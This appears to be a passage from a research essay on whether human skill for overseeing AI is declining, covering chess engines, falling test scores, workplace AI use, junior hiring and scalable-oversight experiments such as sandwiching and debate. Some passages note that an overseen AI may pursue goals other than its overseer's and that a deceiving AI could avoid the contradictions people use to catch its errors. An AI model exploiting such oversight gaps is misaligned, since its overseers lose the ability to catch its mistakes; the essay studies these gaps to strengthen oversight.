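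A direct test would mix strong engine moves with subtly bad ones and ask grandmasters to separate them without an engine. Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters only lines that AlphaZero preferred, so it is impossible to know whether a grandmaster who called one of its ideas "clever" would have said the same of a convincing but bad one.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* argues that an AI no better than people cannot judge human decisions with authority. People judging a much stronger AI should have the same problem, except where checking a move is far easier than finding it. A grandmaster will spot a move that loses a rook in three moves, but is much less likely to spot one that leads to a slightly worse position 20 moves later. A strong engine's remaining errors are more likely to be of the second kind.

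### Does a human partner still help?

In centaur chess, a person and an engine play as a team. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments. They concluded that adopting engines made players' traditional competitive skills obsolete. Some players were still consistently better than others at working with engines.

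This suggests that playing well with an engine can require quite different skills from playing well alone. It does not show that the best teams were stronger than an engine alone, because their players may only have interfered with the engine less than others did. The tournaments also predate today's engines.

Top engines are rated hundreds of points above humans, so letting a human choose an engine's moves probably doesn't improve its play. If the stakes are similar each time, a person who overrules the engine has to be right more than half the time to help the team. A person might help in other ways, such as choosing which positions the engine should spend more time on or steering the game towards an opening that troubles the opponent. Even someone who can't improve a working engine's play might notice when it malfunctions. Centaur players, who team up with an engine, can assume it is trying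 to win, but someone overseeing an AI may have to consider that it is pursuing a different goal from theirs.

### Why these games may mislead

Chess and Go are unusually well suited to learning from a machine. A player can use an engine to find out within seconds which move was a mistake and how serious it was, and can check its suggestions by playing the position out. People who review AI output rarely get feedback this quick or reliable.

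The rules of chess also stay the same, so a player can keep building on what she learned ten years ago. Programmers have to learn new tools all the time, and each one brings another risk of never-skilling.

The players' motives differ even more. People take up chess because they enjoy it, and those who reach the top chose to study it for thousands of hours. Studies of the top 20 leave out everyone who lost interest. Using an engine during a tournament game is cheating, so players know they will soon have to perform without one, and every tournament guarantees them some unaided practice. Most offices discourage unaided work, because an employee who solves a problem by hand when AI could have done it looks slow.

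## Intelligence and school test scores across generations

Chess and Go professionals are a tiny, self-selected group. Intelligence and school test scores give some idea of how ability has changed in the general population, from which most professions recruit.

For most of the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Intelligence tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so fifty years of gains at that rate equal one standard deviation. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that worldwide scores rose between 1909 and 2013 by about 35 points for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and by about 25 points for crystallised intelligence,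 or accumulated knowledge.

These gains are hard to take at face value. Scores on whole tests rose by about 30 points, so the average person of 1909 would score about 70 by 2013 standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn did not think that higher scores necessarily meant greater mental ability, and he expected the gains to end.

Intelligence test scores have fallen in several countries. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) cites falls of 2 points in Finland between 1997 and 2009 and 3.8 points in France between 1999 and 2009. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* mentions reversals in seven European countries among people who took tests between 1975 and 2012.

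### Comparing brothers in Norway

Norway has some of the best data on the reversal because for decades it tested nearly every young man for military service. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose up to the 1975 birth cohort and then fell. According to *Reason*, they estimated the fall at about a third of a point a year, or a little over five points between the 1975 and 1991 cohorts.

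Between the 1977 and 1985 birth years, conscripts' scores fell from older to younger brothers by roughly 2.6 points, almost the same rate as in the population. This counts against the theories that the reversal happened because less able parents were having more children or because immigration had changed who took the test. If a changing mix of families explained the decline, brothers would score about the same on average, apart from a small disadvantage for later-born children, because they have the same parents. The comparison also counts against parental education and family size as main causes, because brothers largely share them.

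In Bratsberg (2019), *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, the decline between brothers matches the decline between families only after several statistical corrections. A simpler comparison of brothers shows a much smaller decline. One correction accounts for missing scores. More men had no score in the later years, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages understated the fall. The corrections seem reasonable, and even the simpler comparison shows a decline.

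The cause must therefore be something that changed over time and affected younger brothers more than older ones, such as schooling or reading habits. The study does not identify the cause, and it cannot rule out that the test had become outdated, because the younger brother answered the same questions several years later.

### An online test of American adults

Dworak and colleagues' own data come from 394,378 American adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. The survey included questions from an open intelligence test. The researchers compared people of the same age, from 18 to 60, who took the survey in different years. Overall scores fell by about 2 points a decade on average, or about 3.5 after adjusting for education and gender. The fall was steepest among people aged 18 to 22, at about 5 points a decade.

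Scores fell on matrix puzzles, in which people find the missing shape in a pattern, and on series of letters and numbers. Verbal reasoning scores stayed roughly flat. Scores on mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes rose between 2011 and 2018 by 4.5 points a decade, or about 2 after adjustment. Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023) is wrong about verbal reasoning when it describes a reversal in every category but one. It also cautions that lower scores don't mean lower mental ability.

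This is weaker evidence than the Norwegian data because the participants were volunteers, and the kind of person who takes an online personality quiz could easily have changed in 13 years. Adjusting for education helps with this but creates another problem. As more people go to college, the average college student becomes less exceptional, so scores can fall at every level of education even if nobody's ability has changed.

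The mix of questions may also have affected the scores. Each person saw only some of the questions, and their overall score was their average on the ones they answered. From 2011 to 2018, the adjusted overall score, which included the rotation questions, fell faster than the reported average for any of its four parts. This may be because the figures for the parts do not all cover the same years, but it would also happen if later participants had received more of the harder questions.

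### Does the test still measure the same thing?

A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability can expect the same score regardless of their generation. A vocabulary question from the 1950s about a word that has since gone out of use lacks this property, because a young man today may get it wrong even if he is as able as his grandfather was.

Researchers check for this with a model of how each part of a test depends on general ability:

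expected score on part j = a_j + b_j × g

Here g is a person's general ability, b_j is how strongly part j of the test depends on it, and a_j is the expected score on that part for someone whose g is zero, usually the average. Measurement invariance requires a_j and b_j to stay the same in every generation. If they do, a fall in g lowers scores on every part, by an amount that depends on b_j. If scores fall on one part but stay flat on another, a change in general ability can't be the whole explanation.

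That is roughly what happened in Norway. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) analysed scores from the Norwegian military test, which has not changed since 1954. The rise until 1993 came mainly from the matrix puzzles, and the later fall came mainly from word comprehension and numerical reasoning. They attribute both to specific abilities and changes in how the test worked, not to a change in general ability. According to the blogger Cremieux, in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever a_j had to be the same for every generation.

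Men who took the test in 1993 were born around 1975, so this is the same turning point that Bratsberg and Rogeberg found. Their five-point fall is therefore probably not a fall in general intelligence. RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a forum post about the paper's charts, says that matrix scores have held steady for the past generation, while arithmetic scores are now lower than in 1957. According to the post, the researchers attribute the vocabulary decline to outdated words and the arithmetic decline to a shift in schools from calculating by hand to understanding concepts.

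The vocabulary decline may not matter much, but the arithmetic decline is probably a real loss of a specific skill and a possible precedent for AI. Schools spent less time on arithmetic after machines took it over, and a generation grew up worse at it but no worse at abstract reasoning. An overseer who needed to check sums by hand would be worse off, even with her general ability intact.

Scores sometimes fall even on tests that pass the check. Oberleiter and colleagues gave a test of reasoning with shapes to 19,474 German 15-year-olds in 2012, 2018 and 2022. Scores fell by 5.1 to 5.7 points over the ten years, depending on the method. (They report 4.7 to 5.2 points a decade, apparently because they counted 2012 to 2022 as eleven years.) The questions kept the same relationship to the underlying ability throughout, so Oberleiter and colleagues regard the fall as genuine.

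However, most of it happened by 2018, and students took the 2012 test on paper and the later ones on a computer. The check would detect a change that made some questions harder relative to others, but it could easily miss one that made all of them harder in proportion, such as reading from a screen or trying less.

In Norway, matrix scores held steady while vocabulary and arithmetic scores fell, which suggests that a population can lose some abilities while keeping others. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) suggests that abilities have become less closely linked, perhaps because people specialise more. If so, average intelligence scores are becoming worse at predicting whether people can do the kind of checking that AI oversight requires.

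### Falling school scores in PISA 2025

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, and the results came out in September 2026.

Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, according to the OECD's announcement. *Student performance in PISA 2025* fits a straight line through all the rounds since 2015 and estimates declines of 27 and 24 points. Students of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year, so the fall in reading equals well over a year of school. The fall is a little under 0.3 standard deviations, equivalent to about four points on an intelligence test. Since 2022, reading has fallen by 14 points and mathematics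 by 9, while science has not changed significantly.

Some of the fall in reading scores may reflect less effort. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of students who rushed through simple sentences and got them wrong rose from almost 7% to 11%. Scores fell more in the later parts of the reading test than in the earlier ones, and success rates fell fastest on questions about long texts. In most countries, students also reported trying less hard than students in earlier rounds had. This lower effort resembles the skipping of fraction problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but for most of this period students had no chatbots to become used to.

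The pandemic is not a simple explanation either. Sweden did not close its schools in spring 2020, and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and had no significant change.

### Students who use AI score lower in science

The OECD reports that 46% of students across its member countries now use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who use AI for particular schoolwork tasks, such as summarising or drafting, score about 20 points lower in science than non-users. But students who use it every week for general purposes do about as well as non-users. Regular users whose schools teach them about AI do slightly better, though such teaching is more common among better-off students.

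None of this shows that AI lowered anyone's score. PISA tests each student once, and students choose how they use AI. Those who find science hard have more reason to use it for help with their homework.

Selection alone could produce the whole 20-point gap. Suppose AI has no effect on learning, and half of students average 502 in science while the other half average 462. If a quarter of the stronger half and three quarters of the weaker half use AI for homework, users will average 472 and non-users 492.

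The science trend also makes it unlikely that AI caused all of the gap. Hardly any students had a chatbot like ChatGPT in 2022. If a third of students used AI in the harmful way by 2025, and this lowered their scores by 20 points each, the average should have fallen by nearly 7 points. The OECD average fell by 3, which is small enough to be due to chance. Something else could have raised science scores at the same time and offset some of the harm from AI. Randomised trials, such as those of AI tutors, are much better evidence of what AI does to learning than the gap or the trend.

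### What happened before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Almost all the students in PISA's 2022 round had taken their tests by then, so that round measured performance just before chatbots became common.

| Test | Period | Change | Part of the fall before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian conscripts (Bratsberg and Rogeberg) | Born 1975 to 1991 | About −5 points | All |
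| American adults (Dworak and colleagues) | 2006 to 2018 | −2 to −3.5 points a decade | All |
| German 15-year-olds (Oberleiter and colleagues) | 2012 to 2022 | −5.1 to −5.7 points | All |
| PISA reading, OECD average | 2015 to 2025 | −28 PISA points | About half |
| PISA mathematics, OECD average | 2015 to 2025 | −22 PISA points | About three fifths |
| PISA science, OECD average | 2015 to 2025 | −7 PISA points | Probably most |

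Chatbots cannot have caused the reversal of the Flynn effect or started the decline in PISA scores, because both began before 2022. Any model of AI-driven skill loss that is fitted to PISA scores also has to account for the decline before that year.

AI could still have contributed to the declines after ChatGPT's release. Reading scores fell by about 2 points a year between 2015 and 2022, and by nearly 5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. Mathematics scores held steady until 2018 and have since fallen by about 3 points a year, both before and after the release. Chatbots can summarise a book as easily as they can solve an equation, so it is unclear why they would speed up only the decline in reading. The faster decline in reading could also come from the time students spend on social media, which rose between 2022 and 2025, or from lessons they missed earlier in their schooling.

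### Reading skills after school

A weak score at 15 does not determine how well someone will read as an adult. The OECD also tests people aged 16 to 65 in its Survey of Adult Skills, but the latest round dates from 2023, too soon after ChatGPT's release to show the effect of years of use.

The PISA 2025 report uses this survey to track the cohort that was about 15 in 2009. In many countries, including Germany, Japan, England and the Nordic countries, this cohort read better at around 30 than at 15. In Hungary, Korea, Lithuania, New Zealand and the Slovak Republic, the cohort had improved by early adulthood, but the gain had largely disappeared by 30. Chile, Israel, Italy and Spain showed no significant change overall. These comparisons are approximate because the two surveys use different tests and different samples of people.

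So today's 15-year-olds could make up some of the lost ground, but only through study and work, where AI may now do much of the reading and writing that helped earlier generations improve.

### How a small fall affects the top

Even a small fall in the average can greatly reduce the number of people with very high scores. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and everyone's score falls by three points. A score of 145 would then be 3.2 standard deviations above the average instead of 3, and the share of people above it would fall by nearly half, from 0.135% to about 0.069%. In a country with four million births a year, the number of people above 145 in each birth year would fall from about 5,400 to 2,750.

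| Score | Share above it before | After a 3-point fall | After a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 145 | 0.135% | 0.069% | 0.043% |

This is the tutoring calculation in reverse, and it depends on everyone losing the same amount. If the standard deviation also grew, from 15 points to 16, a score of 145 would again be exactly 3 standard deviations above the new average of 97. The share of people above 145 would return to 0.135%, so the country would have as many top scorers as before the average fell.

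In PISA science, the score that marks the top tenth of students has been stable since 2006, while the score that marks the bottom tenth is the lowest on record. In mathematics, the top-tenth score fell by 5 points between 2022 and 2025, while the average fell by 9. In reading, the top-tenth score fell nearly as much as the average, by 13 points compared with 14. Dworak and colleagues cite an American study of teenagers in which reasoning scores rose among the most able and fell among the least able between the late 1980s and early 2000s.

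However, PISA reading scores fell by 20 points among students from better-off families between 2022 and 2025, and by 4 points among those from poorer families. If professions recruit mostly from better-off families, their pool of recruits may be shrinking faster than the results for high scorers suggest.

PISA is also weak evidence about people with IQ scores above 145. The top tenth begins about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, but 145 is three standard deviations above it, and only about one person in 740 scores higher. Few tests have enough very hard questions to measure such people well. A high score also doesn't make someone an expert. If more talented people chose to work on AI oversight, the field could gain skilled reviewers even if the population had fewer high scorers.

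### When today's students become overseers

A 15-year-old who took the PISA test in 2025 will be 25 in 2035. On average, fluid intelligence peaks at about that age, while accumulated knowledge keeps growing until about 60. A reviewer also needs some years in the job. The professionals whose task completion times METR uses had about five years of relevant experience on average. This student would have that much around 2040, or somewhat earlier if she skips university. Any effect AI had on her schooling can therefore hardly affect professional oversight before the mid-2030s.

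Some of the people in the earlier lower-scoring cohorts are already in the workforce. The youngest Norwegian conscripts in Bratsberg and Rogeberg's study are now about 35, and the students in PISA's 2015 round are about 26. If their lower scores reflect a real loss of skill, that loss already affects some of today's reviewers, and AI did not cause it.

Most people who will start reviewing AI output before 2030 are already at university or in their first jobs, and they have had chatbots while learning their profession. PISA and the 2023 survey of adults tested them too early to measure how this affected their skills.

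## Surveys, hiring records and public forums as signs of lost practice

Until someone tests these young professionals, forecasters have only indirect evidence about them. They would need some of it even with test results, because a large effect on each user hardly matters if few overseers use AI. A profession can also lose ability because fewer people enter it, even if none of its members get worse.

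### How many people use AI at work

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier, the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, also written for Gallup.

The people most likely to oversee AI use it much more than other workers do. In the technology industry, 44% of employees use AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in the other seven industries. Gallup reports results by industry, not occupation, so the technology figure includes sales staff as well as programmers. The share is probably higher among programmers alone.

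This difference matters for a forecast. Suppose daily use lowered a person's chance of catching a planted error by ten percentage points, and less frequent use did no harm. The average chance would then fall by 1.6 points among all employees but by 4.4 points among those in technology. A forecaster who relied on the national figure would miss almost two thirds of the loss among the people most likely to review AI's work.

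Doctors have taken up AI quickly. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 74% of US doctors used generative AI at work at least once a week in March, up from 38% a year earlier. The share using it several times a day rose from 10% to 38%. The survey recruited doctors through online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other doctors. But an American Medical Association survey, described in Pennic's *AMA Survey* (2026), also found that over 80% of doctors use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023.

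How often people use AI is a poor measure of how much practice they lose. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 54% of doctors used AI to summarise literature or analyse data, 44% to draft notes from conversations and 41% to support diagnosis or check drug interactions. A doctor whose AI types her notes still makes every diagnosis, and may have more time to think about it. Neither survey measured the share of judgments that people no longer make on their own, which would be the useful figure for oversight.

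### Asking people whether they are losing skills

The Wolters Kluwer survey also produced the widely quoted finding that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses are concerned about deskilling. It covered only 203 doctors and 152 nurses, so the margins of error are about six and seven points respectively, and the difference between the two professions could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer sells medical reference tools and benefits if doctors distrust general chatbots.

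Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes these doctors and nurses as worried about losing their own skills. However, according to the survey report, they were asked how concerned they were about deskilling, and a doctor could be concerned about her trainees' skills. Among patients, 68% were also concerned, though few can have compared their doctor's work with and without AI. The question probably measures general unease about AI at least as much as anything people have noticed in themselves.

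In the same survey, 73% of the doctors and nurses were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. This figure comes closer to measuring verification capacity, but the survey did not test whether they could spot a wrong answer.

Managers' impressions are no more reliable. *Is AI deskilling you?* (The News International, 2026) reports that half of just over 70 senior executives told Boston Consulting Group that critical skills, including judgement and the ability to evaluate solutions, were eroding in their organisations. Overseers need those skills, but senior executives rarely see staff work without AI, and a thin report could result from lost skill, haste or a bad prompt.

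For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 specific occasions on which they had used generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. This fits automation bias, but it is a correlation between self-reports. It also concerns only the effort people made while using AI. Someone who skims an AI's summary of a routine meeting may be saving her attention sensibly, and could still read closely when it mattered.

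People who always have the tool may not find out which skills they have lost. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. If surveyed a month earlier, they might have said they were confident they could do them.

### Developers who thought they were faster

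In a 2025 trial, METR showed that experienced people can misjudge how AI affects their own work. It recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

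These developers misjudged their speed, which a clock can measure, on work they had just finished. Judging a change in skill is harder, because people have to compare their current skill with what it would have been after a year without AI. The Turkish students in the trial by Bastani and colleagues similarly misjudged how much they had learned. Both groups overestimated how much AI had helped them, but this is weak evidence that doctors underestimate their own loss of skill. People asked about deskilling might exaggerate it because they have read about it.

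The slowdown in METR's original trial is out of date. METR ran a second experiment with newer tools, and in February 2026 it estimated that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. The true speed-up is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

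A developer who turns down unaided work, even when offered pay for it, gets little unaided practice. Her reluctance does not prove that she has lost any skill, since she may still be able to do the work.

### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

Hiring records show how many people get the chance to learn a job, though not how skilled anyone is. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

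Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young people did not leave exposed jobs more often than before, so the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people.

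Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to support their own work. They suggest that AI replaces the written-down knowledge beginners bring from college and complements the tacit knowledge experienced people have gained through practice. If they are right, firms are cutting the work through which beginners become experienced, and the people they don't hire would be a case of never-skilling.

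The researchers do not present this as proof that AI caused the decline, and the statistical evidence is weaker than the 19% figure might suggest. Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have a degree halves that gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. Adjusting for education may go too far, because if AI replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. However, the gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, and employment trends in the exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

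Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed in their response to an earlier version of the study. Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as a rival explanation. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77, and that either measure alone predicts the fall in junior hiring about equally well. In the American payroll data, though, adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work only reduces the gap from 18 to 15 points, and education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation than remote work.

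French data show a similar pattern to the American data. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, so some of the fall in hiring may have come from firms having fewer vacancies to fill. Firms that use AI intensively also do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

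In Canada the evidence is more mixed. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew until the end of 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30 than for those aged 30 to 49. It was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, which would be surprising if AI were mainly replacing young graduates. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, and hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have become less likely to find work, relative to those in less exposed ones. Both findings could be right, because the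 Bank looked at unemployed workers rather than young recruits.

The cause of a fall in junior hiring matters less for oversight than for employment policy, because someone who isn't hired as a junior engineer misses the practice whether the reason was AI, interest rates or an office that went remote. The cause does affect how long hiring stays low, since it could recover when interest rates fall but probably would not if AI keeps getting better at junior work.

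A shortage of beginners takes years to reduce the number of experienced reviewers. Suppose a profession in which careers last 40 years has, since the start of 2023, hired a fifth fewer beginners each year than it did before. After four years it is only 2% smaller, and the missing people would all have had less than four years' experience. From 2028, a fifth fewer people each year reach five years' experience, the average among METR's professionals.

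Hiring fewer beginners could make future reviewers better or worse. Firms may choose better beginners and give each of them more attention, but they may also expect each one to produce more with AI, which would leave less time for learning. Payroll records don't show which of these is happening.

### Easy questions disappear from Stack Overflow

Programmers also learn from one another on Stack Overflow, a public website where they post and answer questions, but activity there has declined since ChatGPT came out. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which questions declined first, using more than two million questions from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions, sampled at 30 a day.

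Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later. Intermediate questions fell from 53% to 35%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the difficulty ratings. A similar analysis of 2019 to 2022 found no comparable shift in the mix of topics, so the later shift in topics was probably not just an old trend continuing.

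All of these figures are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't show that programmers now discuss difficult problems more than they used to. If the total fell by 80%, then for every 100 questions originally asked, the number of advanced ones would fall from 15 to about 11. The number of advanced questions rose only if the total fell by less than about 72%.

Han and colleagues conclude that the decline in basic questions was almost entirely in popular subjects, where AI models had plenty of text to learn from. This seems plausible, but their estimates don't establish it. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points for popular tags and by nearly as much, 0.11, for rare ones. Only the first change is statistically significant, but rare tags account for so few questions that a real decline there would be hard to detect.

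It is also unclear what the missing questions mean for skill. A beginner who asks a chatbot why her loop never ends may get an answer sooner than she would from a stranger online, and learn as much from it. If she posts only the questions the chatbot could not answer, the average question on the site gets harder even if nobody's ability has changed. The site's users may also be attempting harder projects because AI handles the easy parts.

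The people who answered questions may have lost more practice than those who asked them. Explaining what is wrong with a stranger's code is very similar to reviewing an AI's code, and less experienced programmers could answer the easy questions. Han and colleagues studied the questions, not the people answering them, so the size of this loss is unknown. Private chats also leave no public answer for the next person to find, and some formal models predict that a community's shared knowledge shrinks as a result. A reviewer who doubts what the AI tells her about a new programming library could then have no independent source to consult.

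## Experiments in which people judge AI that knows more than they do

A reviewer's loss of skill matters for oversight only if less skilled people catch fewer of an AI's mistakes. With a good method, a novice might oversee a strong AI almost as well as an expert could. Forecasters therefore need to know how much success depends on the overseer's skill, so that they can estimate how much a change in human skill would move the date when oversight fails.

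### Sandwiching

Oversight of an AI that knows more than people do is hard to test, because there may be nobody who can check the AI's answers. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching to solve this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts, who stand in for people overseeing a superhuman AI, try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help. The experts check the results only at the end.

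*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried a simplified version, in which an answer key replaced the experts. People could question a chatbot as much as they liked before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and for these people had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the whole story.

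On the exam questions, people alone and the model alone each got 57% right, and the model reached 66% with the best prompting. People using the model got 75%. On the stories, people alone got 49%, the model alone got at most 67%, and people using the model got 77%. Published estimates for experts are 90% on the exam questions and 94% on the stories, so using the model closed a little over half of the gap between novices and experts.

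Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each task because that person outscored the model without help. This made sense, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it removed the participants who could have shown how much an overseer's own ability matters. The experts in a sandwiching experiment can't show this either, because they mark the results and don't oversee the model.

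In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had more than one exchange with the model about it. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation supports this. Someone who gets 57% on questions with four options might know 43% of the answers and guess the others. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she would have guessed, and the model is right 57% of the time, she gets 43% + 0.57 × 57%, or about 76%. That is almost exactly what people scored with the model. The calculation assumes that she can tell which answers she knows, and that the model does as well on the questions she doesn't know as on the others. People probably talked longer about harder questions, so the reanalysis does not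 prove that questioning the model was useless.

An overseer who works this way catches an error only if she already knows the answer. Her catch rate is therefore 43%, and it falls by one point for every point of knowledge she loses. It also falls as the model improves, because the errors that remain will more often be about things she doesn't know.

### When people know little that the model doesn't

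Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on subjects most people know nothing about. In the first, 192 people answered two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They got 55% right alone, little better than guessing. They got 71% after talking to a model, but would have got 75% by accepting the answers it gave when researchers asked it directly.

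Accepting every answer would have caught no errors, though, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. The model had answered one of each participant's questions wrongly, for a total of 192 errors. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (38%). In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. People got there by noticing contradictions or piecing together information from the model in only 40 cases (21% of the 192). Such contradictions may become rarer as models improve, and an AI that was trying to deceive would avoid them.

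Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online without AI. They scored 74%, or 73% if they also had a checklist written by GPT-4. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who verifies three true details in a wrong answer may then trust its conclusion.

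### Judging a debate between two AI systems

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday oversight resembles consultancy, since a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But most AI tools people rely on at work are right much more than half the time.

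In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judged answers to questions about a story that only the AI systems could read. The judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. People who can read the story score about 89% or higher, so the debate made up for nearly all of what the judges were missing.

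However, the judges lacked only information. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, a debater could have made up a different story. When they tested models as judges, stronger models were more accurate than weaker ones, whichever model was debating. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made it less accurate.

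Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only models as judges, and included tasks such as mathematics and science questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks too, but judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered the question themselves. The weakest judge did worse after a debate than alone. Kenton and colleagues think it was too weak to learn much from the arguments, which suggests that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate helps.

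They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. On these tasks it chose the correct answer 84% of the time, and the judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right.

Two newer experiments tested people on factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. When they started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. The judges could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent.

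*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked about technologies unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, but a single adviser made no significant difference. Accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing because many judges began with a false belief about the topic.

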